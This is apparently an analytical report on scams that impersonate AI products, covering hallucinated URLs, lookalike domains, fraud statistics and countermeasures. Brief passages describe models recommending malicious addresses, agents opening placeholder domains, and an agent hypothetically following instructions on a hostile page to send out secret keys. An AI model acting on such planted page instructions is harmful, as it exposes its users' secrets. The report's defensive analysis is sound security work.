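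Unit 42 tested two small, inexpensive models, released in April and June 2025, on questions about 913 brands. A program researched each brand's products, then wrote questions about its websites and services, producing 685,339 questions across all the brands. Both models answered at three settings of "temperature", which controls how predictable their word choices are. The researchers collected every web address in the answers, looked up whether each one existed, and checked those that did for signs of fraud or malware.

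The models produced about 2.1 million different addresses, and 37% of them didn't work (44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other). Another 0.61% (13,229 addresses) were already recorded as malicious, mostly for malware.

These rates do not show how often an ordinary user would receive a bad address. Unit 42 wrote the questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to answer as if a false assumption were true. One question asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, whether or not a public one existed. The researchers also discarded answers that contained no address, so answering "I don't know" did not improve a model's rate. Newer chatbots that search the web before answering may invent far fewer addresses.

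Unit 42's estimate that scammers could register about 250,000 of the invented domains also conflicts with its own breakdown. Of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere, only 10.8%, or about 87,000, were on domains nobody owned. The rest were missing pages or subdomains of domains that already had owners, which scammers could not register. If the breakdown is right, scammers could register at most about 87,000 of the domains.

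The researchers then watched for new registrations of the invented domains and found several that scammers had used. Unit 42 hides the brand names but shows part of most domains:

| Target | Visible part of the domain | When the scammer registered it |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's marketplace | None | 23 days after a model suggested it |
| Postal delivery service | "post-app" | 51 days after |
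| Betting company | "-login" | 45 days after |
| Another betting company | "-es" | 40 days after |
| European bank | "empresas" ("companies") | 35 days after |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | "business" | 11 months before |

Several of these sites were plainly fraudulent. The marketplace copy stole card details, and the postal site offered a malicious Android app. But Unit 42's claim that criminals are "actively weaponizing" invented addresses goes further than the evidence. Most of the names are ordinary combosquatting, which scammers were doing long before language models existed. The scammer who targeted the Emirati bank registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models suggested it. With tens of thousands of names on a watch list, some matches would be likely even if no scammer had used a model to choose a name.

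The maker of the marketplace copy used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but this does not show that the assistant also suggested the domain. Unit 42 does not identify any victim who reached one of these sites through a model's answer. The research shows that models sometimes recommend malicious addresses and that their guesses can predict which domains scammers will buy.

None of the published examples involved an AI company. New AI products could be especially vulnerable, since a model trained before a launch cannot have learned the official address and may have to guess. Unit 42 did not compare new brands with old ones, so this is untested.

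Unit 42 considers AI agents the most serious potential victims. A person who follows a bad link still has to enter a password or run a file, whereas an agent might open the page, follow instructions on it and send out secret keys without asking anyone. The concern is reasonable, but Unit 42 reports no case of this happening. The clearest cases of AI systems being misled, such as Bing's AI recommending the fake OpenClaw installer, involve pages that already existed.

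### Placeholder domains in agent skills

Programmers often put a made-up address in their instructions and expect the reader to replace it with a real one. Addresses ending in .example are safe for this, but many programmers invent something more natural, such as "your company" followed by .com, which is a domain somebody can own.

Manifold Security found placeholder domains of this kind redirecting visitors to scams. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills. The redirects were cloaked so that only some visitors saw them, and the researchers observed them on Macs. Infoblox found similar behaviour on parked domains.

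The 349 skills differ from the malicious ones on ClawHub, which were written to infect people. An author who copied a common placeholder may not have known that it led anywhere. The risk is that an agent will mistake the example for a real address and open it. The redirects are documented, but the number of skills does not show how many agents opened the addresses or whether any agent came to harm.

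## What the counts of 2026 show about scale

Sophos counted 30 cases of fake AI software in a year, while Kaspersky (2026), another security company, reported more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services in about four months. Both figures can be right because the companies count different things on different computers. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026) adds a count from ANY.RUN, which runs a sandbox where people can safely open suspicious files and links on an isolated computer.

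| Publisher | Period | What one unit is | Count | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 2 July 2025–29 June 2026 | A security case that analysts reviewed | 30 | Mostly customers that pay Sophos to monitor their computers |
| Kaspersky | January–early May 2026 | A detected attack by malware or an unwanted program posing as an AI service | Over 92,000 | Users of Kaspersky's products worldwide |
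| ANY.RUN | April–October 2026 | A public sandbox test | 1,258 | People who submit files and links to ANY.RUN |

All three companies sell protection against the threats they count.

### Cases, detections and tests

Sophos reviewed 86 cases tagged for AI activity and kept only 34. In 25 of the others, a legitimate AI tool for developers had set off an alarm, and in 27 an AI keyword appeared only incidentally. Counting all 86 would have made the total two and a half times as high. Analysts then added four cases they knew from other investigations and classified 30 of the resulting 38 as software impersonation.

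The 38 cases are weak evidence that attackers imitate AI products far more often than they use AI themselves. Only three involved attackers using AI, but the tag missed all three, and analysts added them by hand along with one other case. The tag probably missed them because malware written with an AI model need not mention AI at all, whereas a fake Claude installer has "Claude" in its name or web address. Sophos also doesn't give the total number of cases it handled that year, so the share that involved fake AI software is unknown.

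Kaspersky's headline refers to "malware attacks", but the 92,000 also include "potentially unwanted applications", which are programs that are not clearly malicious, such as aggressive advertising software. The company doesn't publish the split between malware and these applications or define an attack. If each detection counts as one, a person who tries to open the same file three times may add three to the total. Kaspersky's software caught these files, so the figure is closer to a count of attempts than of victims. In August, Shivam (2026) gave 92,000 as the figure for 2026 in *Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks*, without mentioning that the count had stopped in early May.

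A sandbox test is further removed from a victim, because one test may concern a file that nobody else received or a campaign that infected thousands of people, and several people may test the same file. ANY.RUN recorded 2.1 million investigations in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 1,258 tests would be about 0.03% of half a year's total, though the true share could be higher because the 1,258 include only public tests. The article is aimed at security providers that might buy ANY.RUN's service, and the emphasis in its headline is on American companies, although only 16% of the targets with a known country were in the United States.

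The counts also differ on which brand attackers imitate most. Claude's name appeared in 26 of Sophos's cases, while in Kaspersky's worldwide total, ChatGPT accounted for 49% of attacks and Claude and Gemini for 18% each. One possible reason is that Sophos's monitoring customers are organisations, whose developers may well search for Claude Code, the subject of many fake installation guides. Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) reports a somewhat higher share for Claude, 24%, among the company's small and medium-sized business customers, compared with 42% for ChatGPT and 20% for DeepSeek.

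OpenClaw was the subject of some of the year's best-documented scams, but few of the attacks counted here used its name. Kaspersky's *Inside the 2026 SMB threat landscape* (2026) reports "hundreds" of attacks disguised as OpenClaw between January and April, compared with 33,352 disguised as five popular AI services. Most of the attacks in this count used names that had been famous for at least a year, which is evidence against launches being the main source of the fraud. However, far more people search for ChatGPT than for a new agent, so the risk to each person searching could still be higher after a launch.

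### A baseline for AI-related domains

Unit 42 classed 28.75% of AI-related domains as suspicious, which it said was 22 times the rate for new domains in general. That implies a general rate of about 1.3%, far below other estimates. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) estimates that at least 10% of new domains are malicious.

Interisle, a consulting firm, examined the 84,961,989 domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top, which exclude country codes such as .ai. It compared them with eight blocklists and with lists of domains from known criminal campaigns. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of the domains, or 10%, had appeared on at least one of these lists. Interisle judged that criminals had registered about 98% of these themselves and hacked the rest later.

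Interisle also estimated how many malicious domains the lists had missed or not yet added. Based on what had happened to the previous year's domains, it assumed that another 2% of the 2025 names would be listed by the end of 2026, for a total of about 10.1 million. It then applied a finding by ICANN researchers that for every three listed domains, two more seemed to come from the same batches of purchases:

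10.1 million × 5/3 = 16.8 million, or about 20% of the new domains

Interisle calls this projection conservative, but it may count some domains twice, because the lists could later add some of the related names. When the firm looked for related names under four endings, it found 38% to 63% more than were on the lists, whereas the projection adds 67%. Adding only 38% would lower the estimate to 13.9 million, or 16%. The 10% figure is therefore much better supported than the 20%.

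Interisle also cites Infoblox, which classed 25.1% of the new domains it saw in 2025 as "malicious or suspicious". The choice of baseline makes an enormous difference to how dangerous AI-related names appear:

| Baseline for new domains in general | Rate | 28.75% divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, implied | 1.3% | 22 |
| Interisle, on a list by May 2026 | 10% | 2.9 |
| Interisle, estimated total | 20% | 1.4 |
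| Infoblox, malicious or suspicious | 25.1% | 1.1 |

The smaller ratios do not mean that Unit 42's figure is wrong. Unit 42 studied AI-related domains from November 2022 onwards, while the other baselines are for 2025, when abuse may have been more common. Unit 42 also counted grayware, which is not clearly malicious, while Interisle relied mainly on lists of phishing, malware and spam domains. Some of Interisle's domains also had more than 16 months to appear on a list.

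Even so, the figure of 22 is hard to accept. If 10% of new domains were also harmful in the years Unit 42 studied, a general rate of 1.3% would mean that its method caught only about one harmful domain in eight. If the method missed the same share of harmful AI-related domains, their true number would be more than twice the number of AI-related domains in existence, which is impossible. Either abuse was much rarer in those years, or Unit 42 examined AI-related domains more closely, or by a broader definition, than other domains.

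The comparison also depends on the mix of domain endings. In Interisle's data, malicious registrations made up 4.9% of new .com names but 34.6% of new .top names. Unit 42's 28.75% is almost six times the .com rate but less than the .top rate. Rates vary even more by registrar, from under 5% at GoDaddy to 88% at NiceNIC. A fair comparison would pair each AI-related domain with another domain bought on about the same day, with the same ending and from the same registrar, then check both against the same lists for the same length of time.

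### More fraud or a new disguise

If a criminal who used to send fake invoices switches to fake Claude installers, counts of AI-related fraud rise but the total amount of fraud may not. Such a switch is plausible because the malicious program in the fake DeepSeek installer of April 2026 was also circulating under many other names. But a new disguise could also increase total fraud by reaching people who would never have opened a fake invoice.

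Kaspersky's data on small and medium-sized businesses are the best available evidence because they also cover other disguises. The data come from customers who agreed to share them.

| Disguise | Attacks, January–April 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI services | 33,352 | Almost five times as many |
| Telegram, WhatsApp, Zoom and Microsoft Teams | 414,736 | "Marginally" changed |
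| Six office and collaboration tools | Over 24,000 | Not stated |

Only about 7% of these attacks were disguised as AI services. Those attacks rose by roughly 26,500, while the number disguised as communication apps hardly changed, which suggests that most of the AI-themed attacks added to the total rather than replacing other attacks. Replacement is still possible, because a fall of just 6% in attacks disguised as communication apps would have cancelled out the whole increase, and Kaspersky might still have described such a fall as marginal.

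The number of different malicious files posing as AI services grew by 21% to just over 1,100, much more slowly than the number of attacks. Each file accounted for about 30 attacks on average, up from about seven a year earlier. Attackers seem to have distributed each file more widely, perhaps through advertising, or more employees were looking for AI software and finding the fakes.

Kaspersky's previous edition counted files rather than attacks, so its headline figures are not comparable with those of 2026. IT-Online reports that files imitating ChatGPT rose by 115% in early 2025, to 177. Imitations of older products also grew. Files imitating Zoom rose by nearly 13% to 1,652, and those imitating Microsoft Teams doubled, according to Pakistan Observer (2025).

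Email and text message scams were growing too. Kaspersky counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), received 40% more reports of people posing as government officials in 2025, partly because of fake messages about unpaid road tolls. AI lures may still have replaced some other lures, because these scams might have grown even faster without them. Attacks disguised as AI services are also too few to noticeably change totals this large. At the rate of early 2026, Kaspersky would detect about 276,000 of them in a year, compared with 144 million email attachments, a ratio of 0.2%.

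Security companies could learn more by following one operation over time. Microsoft and Trend Micro have shown that they can recognise the same malware under different brand names. If they published weekly infections for each name, readers could compare an increase under "Claude" with the figures for the operation's fake games and video editors. A matching fall in those figures would suggest that the Claude lure had replaced the others, while a rise in total infections would suggest that the operation was reaching new victims.

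### What official loss figures cover

None of the official loss figures from the United States or the United Kingdom counts scams that impersonate AI products separately. The AI-linked amounts in those figures are a poor measure of losses to these scams, as a fake token's market capitalisation is of what its buyers lost.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The label means only that the complaint mentioned AI. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the report describes scammers who use AI to write messages to victims or to make fake videos of celebrities. In such cases AI is mainly the scammer's tool, and the victim may not have been looking for an AI product.

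The malware category fits fake installers best, but it contains only 42 AI-related complaints and $1.2 million in losses. Both figures could be far too low. The FBI assigns each complaint to one type of crime, so a loss that began with an infostealer taking passwords might be counted under identity theft or personal data breach. Many victims may never connect the loss with a program they installed weeks earlier. The published categories also add up to only 13,496 complaints, about 60% of those labelled as AI-related. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to compare with the launches of those years.

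Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, and nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses, according to the FTC. The business category presumably includes money paid for subscriptions on fake ChatGPT sites, but it covers companies of every kind, so losses to people posing as AI companies could be a tiny part of it.

Sims reports that victims in the United Kingdom named AI as a factor in 956 cases in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, and that their losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These cases can include any use of AI that the victim noticed or suspected. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025, partway through the year, which may have affected the count. The losses are small beside the £879.8 million that investment fraud alone cost British victims in 2025, according to the City of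 London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

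## Countermeasures at the domain name level

A countermeasure works against a launch scam if fewer people lose money, passwords or control of a computer than would have without it. It has to take effect within days, since a victim downloaded the fake DeepSeek V4 installer about four hours after it went online. It also has to keep the scam from moving to another name, as happened when a near-copy of the fake OpenClaw installer appeared the day after GitHub removed the original.

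Research on domain names rarely tests directly whether these measures prevent harm. Researchers count the names companies buy or measure how fast registrars suspend fraudulent ones, but they seldom know how many people a site would otherwise have harmed. Domain measures also don't work against a fake repository on GitHub or a shared conversation on chatgpt.com. Most of the fake Claude Code pages that Push Security listed were on ordinary hosting services, so there was no lookalike domain to buy or seize.

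### Buying the names first

Defensive registration is the only measure a company can complete before anyone has heard of its product. In *The Guardians of Name Street*, Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues measured how much the 500 largest American companies use it. They generated 146 million variations of the companies' main addresses across 383 domain endings and found that 402,934 of them existed. They then looked for signs that the company owned the name, such as the use of its own name servers (the machines that tell browsers where to find a site) or its name or email address in the registration record.

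| Type of lookalike | Registered by anyone | Held by the brand owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed ending | 22,969 | 8,782 | 38.2% |
| Company name written out | 4,352 | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Similar-looking characters | 1,601 | 224 | 14.0% |
| Misspelling | 367,375 | 7,710 | 2.1% |
| All eight types in the study | 402,934 | 19,523 | 4.8% |

The paper gives 0.02% for misspellings, but its own counts give 2.1%. The test for ownership was strict. It missed wal-mart.com, for example, because the record hides the owner and outside companies run the name servers. The researchers estimated that there were about 490 more such cases, which would barely change the total. A more serious gap is combosquatting, which they left out because the possible combinations are endless. Such names, like talvero-download.example, are the most common kind of imitation, and brand owners can hardly hold a larger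 share of them than of the names studied.

Earlier studies disagreed about what share of homograph domains brand owners held. One found 8% and another 1.69%, although both examined the 500 most visited websites at about the same time. Researchers used different evidence of ownership, from page content to registration records, and each kind has gaps. The choice of denominator may matter even more. In Adjibi and colleagues' data, brand owners held 14% of the registered similar-looking names, but only about 0.001% of the 20 million possible ones.

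The lookalike names that companies bought attracted real traffic. Adjibi and colleagues used three years of lookups from an American internet provider to compare the names that six brand-protection firms had bought with lookalikes that were still for sale. Depending on the firm, the purchased names received a median of 78% to 94% of the lookups. However, this comparison leaves out lookalikes that strangers already owned, so it doesn't show that the companies had secured most of the traffic an impostor could receive. The firms also missed some busy names, including a misspelling of blackrock.com that received 95 million lookups while it was available, although misconfigured software may have produced many of them.

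*Shielding Brands*, by Benjamin, Bayer and colleagues, examines whether companies use the early access they get when a new domain ending opens. Trademark holders can buy names before the public in a "sunrise" phase. For the first 90 days of public sales, anyone who tries to buy a name matching a verified trademark receives a warning, and the trademark holder is notified if the sale goes ahead. Some registries collect sunrise applications and auction the contested names, while others sell first come, first served. Specialist registrars buying defensively for 13 prominent brands made 31.3% of those purchases during the two early phases where registries used auctions, and 68.2% where they sold first come, first served.

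The researchers therefore prefer first-come, first-served registration. But their percentages show when companies bought names, not how many names they kept from impostors. The early phases are also of little use to a company releasing a new AI agent, because the most important endings, such as .com and .ai, opened to the public long ago, and only companies that already have a verified trademark can take part in these phases.

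### What full coverage would cost

The 11,170 keyword variants in *ChatScam* give an idea of what buying every variation would cost. At about $10 per name, close to the wholesale price of a .com domain, the yearly bill would be:

11,170 × $10 = $111,700 in one ending

$111,700 × 445 = about $49.7 million in 445 endings

People had registered "chatgpt" under more than 530 domain endings by June 2024, so 445 is not an extreme assumption. A company with one product would need fewer variants, but this list leaves out names with added words. Benjamin and colleagues used 179 words that phishers often attach to brand names. Placing each word before or after a correctly spelled name, with or without a hyphen, gives 716 combinations under one ending. An impostor needs only one of them, which can cost less than $2 under some endings.

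Most of these names would never receive a visitor. Of 210,307 unregistered lookalikes that Benjamin and colleagues saw in a month of passive DNS data, only 1,051 drew more than 100 lookups. At $15 each, registering those 1,051 would cost less than $16,000 for all 370 brands in the study. Established companies can use such data to choose which names to buy, but the data doesn't exist for an agent whose name is still secret, because nobody has looked it up yet.

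Before a launch, a company therefore has to guess, and the exact name in .com, which OpenAI failed to buy for ChatGPT, is the safest choice. The cases since then suggest a short list of further purchases:

- the exact name under .ai, .org, .net and .app
- the name joined to "ai", "app", "download", "install" or "login"
- the most likely misspelling and anything that sounds the same
- after a change of name, the old addresses, if the company may keep them

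Registering around 20 names would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or somewhat more with expensive endings such as .ai. Adjibi and colleagues recommend starting with hyphens and small grammatical changes, such as a plural, with the same ending as the official site. The company has to buy the names before it announces the product, because registrations can surge within a day of the news, as they did for Grok. Owning these names would keep the most convincing ones away from impostors and help people who guess an address, but an impostor could still add a different word. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that attackers may switch to random domains and put the brand in the subdomain.

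### Trademark complaints

A company whose name appears in a domain registered by someone else can use two procedures created by ICANN. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), it must show that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) is a cheaper procedure for obvious cases. It applies mainly to domain endings introduced since 2013 and has not traditionally covered .com.

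| | UDRP | URS |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark required | Registered or unregistered | Registered and in use |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Filing fee | From $1,500 at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | A few hundred dollars |
| Holder's time to respond | 20 days | 14 days |
| Usual duration | About two months | About three weeks |
| Result if the company wins | Transfer or cancellation | Suspension until the registration expires |

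In both procedures, the company files a complaint, the domain is locked against transfer, the holder can respond, and one or more outside experts decide. The lock does not take the website offline. If the company wins a UDRP case, the registrar waits another ten business days before carrying out the decision.

Companies usually win domain name disputes. Benjamin and colleagues found 3,145 disputed names linked to the 370 brands they studied, and 82.7% ended in a transfer to the brand owner. Panels refused only 2%. Companies presumably file when they expect to win, so these rates are weak evidence about the average lookalike domain. Repeated complaints are also expensive. Adjibi and colleagues calculated that the tobacco company Philip Morris International spent between $1 million and $2.8 million on filing fees alone for 696 complaints.

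A new AI product is in a weaker position than a tobacco brand. Its owner may not yet have the registered trademark that the URS requires, and a few days of use may not be enough to prove an unregistered one. OpenAI applied for its "ChatGPT" trademark almost four weeks after the launch. Panels also tend to reject complaints about domains older than the brand, as they did with netlix.com, whose holder registered it before Netflix existed. They can still find bad faith if the buyer clearly acted on news of a coming product, which would cover many of the "grok" purchases. "Claude" is harder because it is also a first name, so Anthropic would need evidence that the holder was targeting its product.

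OpenAI's complaint about ChatGPT.com ended in a settlement, so there was no ruling on whether the first buyer had acted in bad faith. The process is also slow. A typical procedure takes two months, and a site drawing 6,000 visitors a day, as ChatGPT.com did soon after its sale, would receive 360,000 visits in that time. Complaints can recover a valuable name for the long term, but they come too late for people who search for the product in its first week.

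### What registrars and registries must do

Registrars can act much faster than a panel. Since 5 April 2024, their contracts with ICANN have required them to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for it, and registries have a similar duty. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) defines abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. This definition clearly covers a fake Claude installer, but it may not cover a site that resells ChatGPT at a high price or promotes a worthless token.

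ICANN has enforced the duty. CENTR, an association of European registries, reports that ICANN completed 154 investigations in the first six months, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. In August 2026, ICANN withdrew a registrar's accreditation over abuse for the first time. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that the registrar, Trustname.com, advertised itself as "bulletproof" and had left sites imitating banks and a tax agency online for weeks. ICANN sent the company four breach notices in 78 days before ending its contract. The threat of losing their business may influence other registrars, but the process took far longer than scammers need to exploit a launch.

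The DNS Research Federation measured response times by following about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025. The share of reports that led a registrar or registry to disable the domain rose from 13% to 20% within 24 hours of the report, and from 20% to about 55% within seven days. The average response took nine days, but the federation notes that most attacks last no more than 24 hours and some last only two hours.

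This improvement is consistent with the new duty, but the data begin five months after the duty took effect, so there is no earlier rate to compare. The rate also depends on how it is measured. The DNS Research Federation notes that NetBeacon's monthly averages are much higher, at 80% to 90%, but that NetBeacon allows 30 days for a response and, the federation believes, also counts action by hosting companies. The 24-hour rate is the relevant one for a launch scam, and by that measure four out of five reported domains were still working a day later.

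Interisle found even less action when it examined individual domain endings. By September 2025, registrars and registries had removed 16.3% of the blocklisted names in .pink and 9% of those in .gift. In .loan, they removed 7.2% within a year of registration. Interisle chose .pink and .loan because of their suspicious growth, so these two endings are not typical. Many of the names belonged to a criminal network known for investment scams and illegal gambling, activities that ICANN's definition of abuse may not cover.

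To suspend domains faster, registrars would have to act on reports they have not checked, and many reports are never confirmed. *Namecheap saw 116,000 phishing attacks last year* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Namecheap and its sister company Spaceship received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 and confirmed 116,871, or 27%. Some of the others may have been duplicates or have arrived after the page was gone. Still, a registrar that suspended every reported domain would probably take down many innocent sites, and a rival could use false reports to take a genuine AI product offline in its launch week.

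### Bulk purchases and name screening

Registrars could also make it harder to buy names for fraud. Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted domains from 2025 came from bulk purchases, which it defines as at least ten blocklisted names bought through one registrar, each within ten minutes of the one before. The 16 apparent variants of "chatgptplus" that someone bought within half an hour fit this pattern. ICANN has no rules that limit bulk registration, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the GAC, the committee that represents governments at ICANN. A working group is drafting a rule that would require registrars to check a customer's other domains once one proves abusive, and its first report is due by February 2027. ICANN's policy council has postponed work on limiting new customers' access to automated purchasing.

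A check of this kind could remove a scammer's spare domains before they are used, which would address the problem of scams moving to a new name. An ICANN study of October 2026 found at least one related domain for 56.4% of the malicious ones it examined. It looked for names with the same registrar and name servers that had appeared within seconds or hours of one another, then compared their wording. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) points out that these signals look much like ordinary automation. OSIR has an interest in the question because it is a registrar that sells to automated customers, but the point is fair, since a company that buys 20 defensive names in one afternoon leaves much the same trace. Commenters on the proposed duty broadly supported it but asked for safeguards against weak associations, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*.

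Higher prices and identity checks might also help. Interisle cites a study in which each dollar off the price of a domain was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. The link may not be causal, and raising the price of one domain ending could send scammers to a cheaper one. Governments want registrars to verify a buyer's contact details before a domain goes live. Registrars currently have 15 days for this check, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, and a launch scam can be over by then.

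Registrars would address impersonation most directly by screening names. Benjamin and colleagues tested existing practice by trying to buy five domain names resembling popular brands. One registrar recognised a WhatsApp-related name and asked for more details. A second sold it to them but demanded proof of a connection to WhatsApp within three days. They bought the other four without difficulty. Even a registrar that screens well-known brands would need to learn of a new agent before it could screen for its name.

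The main objection to screening is that nobody can tell from a name what its buyer will do with it. United Airlines has fought a long legal battle over untied.com, where a dissatisfied customer publishes complaints about the airline. A filter for similar names would have blocked that name without a hearing. Screening could also catch the volunteers behind openai.ru and businesses that host or teach OpenClaw under its name. Noncommercial groups at ICANN pushed for a narrow definition of abuse to protect lawful speech, according to an article on CircleID. A warning or a short delay for names that match a new product would do less harm than a refusal, and an honest buyer could explain the purchase. But staff would have to read the explanations, and domains sell at very low margins.

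### Blocklists and new domains

A blocklist protects people even if the registrar does nothing, because the browser or network refuses to open the site. But somebody has to find the site first, which can take months, as Kintis and colleagues found for combosquatting. It is hard to measure what share of harmful domains blocklists catch because researchers rarely have a full list to compare with, and the 18% detection rate in *ChatScam* is unreliable.

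Interisle had a better benchmark in the list of more than 332,000 domains that the FBI published in May 2025 and had linked to the criminal network behind many of the .loan and .pink names. Only 56.6% of these domains ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitored, even though the full list was public. Smaller campaigns can avoid detection even more often. The blocklists contained 77 of 442 similar .pink names used to steal Telegram logins.

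Automated analysis of a site's content can find some of what the lists miss. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, in *Echoes of the Past*, built a system that examines a page's code and screenshot, with help from a language model. They tested it on expired domains that somebody had registered again, not on lookalikes. It caught 95% of the malicious sites and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. How useful that would be for lookalikes depends on how many of them are harmful:

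| Harmful names per 100,000 | Caught | Harmless names flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Interisle's rate for new domains) | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 250 (the rate in *Squatspotting*) | 238 | 998 | 19% |

At the lower rate, four out of five alarms would be for harmless sites, even though the system would be equally accurate at both rates. Its actual accuracy on lookalikes could be better or worse.

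Some organisations avoid the delay by blocking every domain less than, say, 30 days old, without determining which ones are harmful. If 10% of new domains are malicious, nine out of ten blocked names would be harmless. This may be acceptable on an office network, where employees seldom need a week-old site and an administrator can make exceptions. It would be much harder to justify for all home connections.

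During a launch, the official site may be only a week old. Steinberger bought domains for OpenClaw shortly before the name change, so a filter that blocks domains less than 30 days old would presumably have blocked the official site along with the copies. A company can avoid this by buying its domain months ahead or by using a subdomain of an established one, as OpenAI did with chat.openai.com. If it uses a subdomain, however, outsiders guess the wrong address.

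Criminals can get around an age limit by leaving domains unused for months. Interisle counted 2.32 million names from 2024 that reached a blocklist only between June and December 2025. Impostors have more trouble doing this around a launch, because they can't register a product's name before they know it. A filter for new domains is therefore better suited to lookalikes of a new agent than to most other fraud. However, an impostor can put the new name in a subdomain of an old domain, which the filter will treat as old. None of the studies above compares infections on networks with and without such a filter, so it is unknown how many victims it would spare.

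## Countermeasures by platforms, developers and users

When a scam is on GitHub, in an app store or on an AI company's own site, the company that runs the platform can remove the single page, app or account, and sometimes does so within hours of a report. A registrar could stop the scam only by taking the whole platform offline.

### Takedowns on platforms

GitHub removed the fake DeepSeek V4 organisation, its repository and the operator's account after Microsoft reported them. Microsoft does not give the removal date, but the repository still ranked at or near the top of several searches on 28 April, four days after it went up, and was gone by 8 June. The first recorded victim downloaded the malware about four hours after the attacker built the page, so even removal the next morning would have been too late for some people.

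Other platforms acted faster, but the scams continued in some form:

| Fake | Removed by | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw installer, February 2026 | GitHub | Within eight hours of the report | A near-copy appeared under a new account the next day |
| Claude download page, July 2026 | Anthropic | 22 July, a day after the first known sightings | One of the outside domains it had used caused infections through August |
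| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 | OpenAI | By 25 September | Researchers found another custom GPT from the campaign two days later |
| "Meta Ads Manager" apps, reported July 2025 | Apple | One at a time | The scammers released 19 new apps within 12 days in late 2026 |

The table probably makes takedowns look less effective than they are, because researchers write about operators who come back and have nothing to report about those who give up. A takedown can also protect many people from the scam even if the operator returns.

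On 13 March 2026, a single run of the campaign distributing the fake "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" targeted over 66,000 devices. The program came from a GitHub repository, which GitHub removed, and Microsoft revoked the certificate that had made the program look trustworthy. Microsoft says this helped prevent tens of thousands of further infections. It does not explain the estimate, but the number is plausible given how many devices one run targeted. Hosting malware on GitHub makes it look more legitimate, but it also lets GitHub cut off the download for everyone at once.

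Publicity seems to get apps removed faster than ordinary complaints do. The Sora copies, "Muse AI" and the 19 Meta apps disappeared from Apple's store within about a day of someone publishing the details.

Many of these fakes reached victims through paid advertisements, so advertising platforms could stop some scams earlier by checking buyers' identities. This would deter anonymous buyers but do less against the thieves who collected advertisers' passwords and one-time codes in October 2026, because the real owners of those accounts could have passed the check. Platforms could also check where an advertisement leads. A reviewer could hold back a Claude Code advertisement that opens a page on a free hosting service, but could miss one like the July 2026 advertisement, which opened the real claude.ai.

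### The sale of trusted signatures

The certificate in the March campaign came from a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, which signed malware for other criminals. A code-signing certificate names a program's publisher, and Windows is less likely to flag a program with a valid signature. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the group obtained its certificates from Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service for software developers. Applicants must prove their identity, and the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Customers paid thousands of dollars, uploaded their malware and got it back signed.

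Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, so the group needed a constant supply. It created over a thousand from May 2025 onwards, and Microsoft revoked over a thousand. Revoking a certificate can invalidate every signature made with it, which helps people who have not yet opened the file but not those whose passwords an infostealer has already stolen.

The group kept adapting as Microsoft closed its accounts, and in February 2026 began giving customers access to virtual machines (simulated computers on a rented server) where they could have their files signed. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that in May the company filed a case against the service in a federal court in New York, seized the group's website, took hundreds of virtual machines offline and blocked the site that hosted its code.

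Criminals' early complaints about difficulty reaching the service, and Fox Tempest's attempt to move its customers to a different one, suggest real disruption in May but do not show how long it lasted. Later cases show that the wider business survived. *Counterfeit installers to system compromise* (Jomadkar, 2026) described an active campaign on 1 September in which attackers imitated software companies and kept regenerating their fake installers. In November, someone used Microsoft's signing service to sign malware disguised as a phone photo. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), an analysis written by the AI model Claude, reports that the three-day certificate was in the name of a Dublin company and that Microsoft had revoked it by 17 November, a week after issuing it. Neither case has a known link to Fox Tempest, so they are evidence of continued demand for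 such fakes rather than of the group's recovery.

Counting fraudulently signed files per month before and after May would be a much better test, but it would still miss attackers who don't need a fraudulent certificate. The fake trading agent, the Beagle installer and the "Plus 5.6" campaign all used a genuine signed program from a well-known company to load a malicious file. Revoking that company's certificate would also break its legitimate software.

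### Rules on released account names

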